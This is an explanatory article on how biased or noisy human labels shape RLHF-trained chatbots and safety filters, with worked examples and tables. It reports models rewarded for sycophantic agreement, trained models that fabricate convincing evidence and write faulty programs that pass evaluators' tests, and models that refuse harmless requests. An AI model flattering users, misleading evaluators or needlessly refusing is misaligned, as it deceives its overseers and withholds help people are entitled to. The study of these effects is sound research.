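Developers often use a reward model to train a chatbot. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can enlarge a small bias. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, tired or distressed raters choose one of two equally good replies 53% of the time. Under the usual preference model, the reward model then scores that reply higher by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

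Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for what happens next:

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. If β is 10, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. A chatbot that used to give each of the two replies half the time would give the favoured one 77% of the time. Random errors in the labels have no consistent direction to amplify, provided there are enough labels for them to average out.

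Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models give higher scores to sycophantic replies, which agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Labeller bias can in theory produce these differences in score, but the experiment didn't trace them to particular labels.

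One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. The paper that proposes this remedy doesn't test it, and the method would need a reliable detector of agreement. A similar penalty could offset annotators' dislike of refusals, but only after someone had identified that bias.

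Optimisation can also change how often annotators make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten for a program. After training, the evaluators approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more correct.

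| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

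Later work casts doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the question task were never given the stories. The model being trained was given such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Since it could hardly learn to answer correctly, its best remaining strategy was to learn to sound correct. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and increases in reward no longer came with decreases in accuracy. When they restored the short extracts, accuracy stayed near chance.

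They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore best taken as a measure of what can happen when a reward can't distinguish true answers from plausible ones. An annotator who judges an AI agent's run from the agent's own summary may create such a reward. The figures also show why developers should remeasure annotators' error rates after each round of training, since rates measured on the old model's outputs may not apply to the new model's.

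### Missed harm and needless refusal

Marking harmful replies safe leads to missed harm, and marking harmless replies unsafe leads to needless refusals or blocked replies. Developers rarely consider these outcomes equally bad. If missing a harmful reply is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block any reply with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe.

Even purely random errors can make a filter with a 10% cut-off block a large share of safe replies. If 10% of labels are flipped, a plainly safe reply has a 10% chance of being labelled unsafe, so small variations in the model's predictions would push many safe replies over the cut-off. The cut-off should instead be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%, to account for the flips. A filter that acts only above 95% would never act, because the chance of an unsafe label can't exceed 90%. Khan and Misri saw this compression in Laya,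 whose average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels and 12.3 points below it with 20% random errors, though errors in the calibration data may have contributed.

The same labelling error can cause different problems, depending on how a developer uses the labels. A filter trained on B's labels would block polite refusals. A chatbot rewarded for avoiding B's "unsafe" labels would learn to stop refusing, and might answer harmful requests instead.

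When training reduces refusals of harmless requests, it often increases unsafe replies to harmful ones, and vice versa. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained a model on several sets of safety preferences. One new set of labels lowered refusals of harmless requests by 3.0 percentage points compared with the original labels. But the model still refused about two-fifths of the harmless requests, and every set of labels made it refuse fewer toxic requests than it had before training. The tests counted refusals without judging the content of the other replies, so some of those replies may have been safe.

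### Cleaning that removes a minority's judgements

Deleting suspicious labels can reduce random error, but it can also remove labels that look suspicious because few annotators share the view behind them. *SafeLens* (2026), a system for screening videos, filters its training data this way, and its developers acknowledge that they may discard some correct labels.

Suppose annotators give 1,000 labels to posts containing a coded insult. 100 labels come from people who recognise the insult and mark the posts unsafe. The other 900 come from people who don't recognise it and mark the posts safe, except for 45 labels marked "unsafe" by mistake. A filter that removes every label to which the model assigns a low probability would delete all 145 "unsafe" labels, including the 100 from people who recognised the insult. The remaining 855 labels would all be "safe", so the cleaned data would look perfectly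 consistent.

Filtering doesn't always hurt minority groups. Liu and colleagues retrained student models on the images the models were most confident about, which in one setting removed a larger share of minority images than of other images. Accuracy on the worst-served group still rose by an average of 4% to 21%, in relative terms, on three datasets. But those images had known correct labels, and the errors came from a supervisor misled by the background. In safety data, the unusual label may be the correct one. Before deleting labels, a developer can check what share of each group's labels the filter would remove and have someone read a sample of those labels.

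### Matching the response to the cause

A response that works for one cause of disagreement can make another worse.

| Cause | Response | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Combine several independent labels, or correct the loss | Rewriting a rule that people already understand |
| Operational failure | Retrain the annotators and relabel the affected items | Taking a majority vote among people with the same misunderstanding |
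| Policy ambiguity | Rewrite the rule, then relabel the items it covers | Removing annotators who chose the less common reading |
| Value pluralism | Decide openly whose values the label represents | Collecting more labels from the same mix of people and calling the majority correct |

It makes sense to settle the policy before retraining annotators, because training on an unclear rule may teach them all the same arbitrary reading of it. That would raise agreement while turning scattered differences into a shared error. Retraining also doesn't change existing labels, so in B's case the developer would need to relabel the 150 refusals, but not the other 850 replies.

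Whose values a developer follows can change the outcome. For the coded insult, a developer who averages all annotators' outputs would get about 14.5% "unsafe" and allow the posts. One who blocks anything that most members of an affected group consider unsafe would remove them, but would also block some posts that most people find harmless. Either rule is defensible, but users and annotators can challenge it only if the developer writes it down and says whose judgement it follows.
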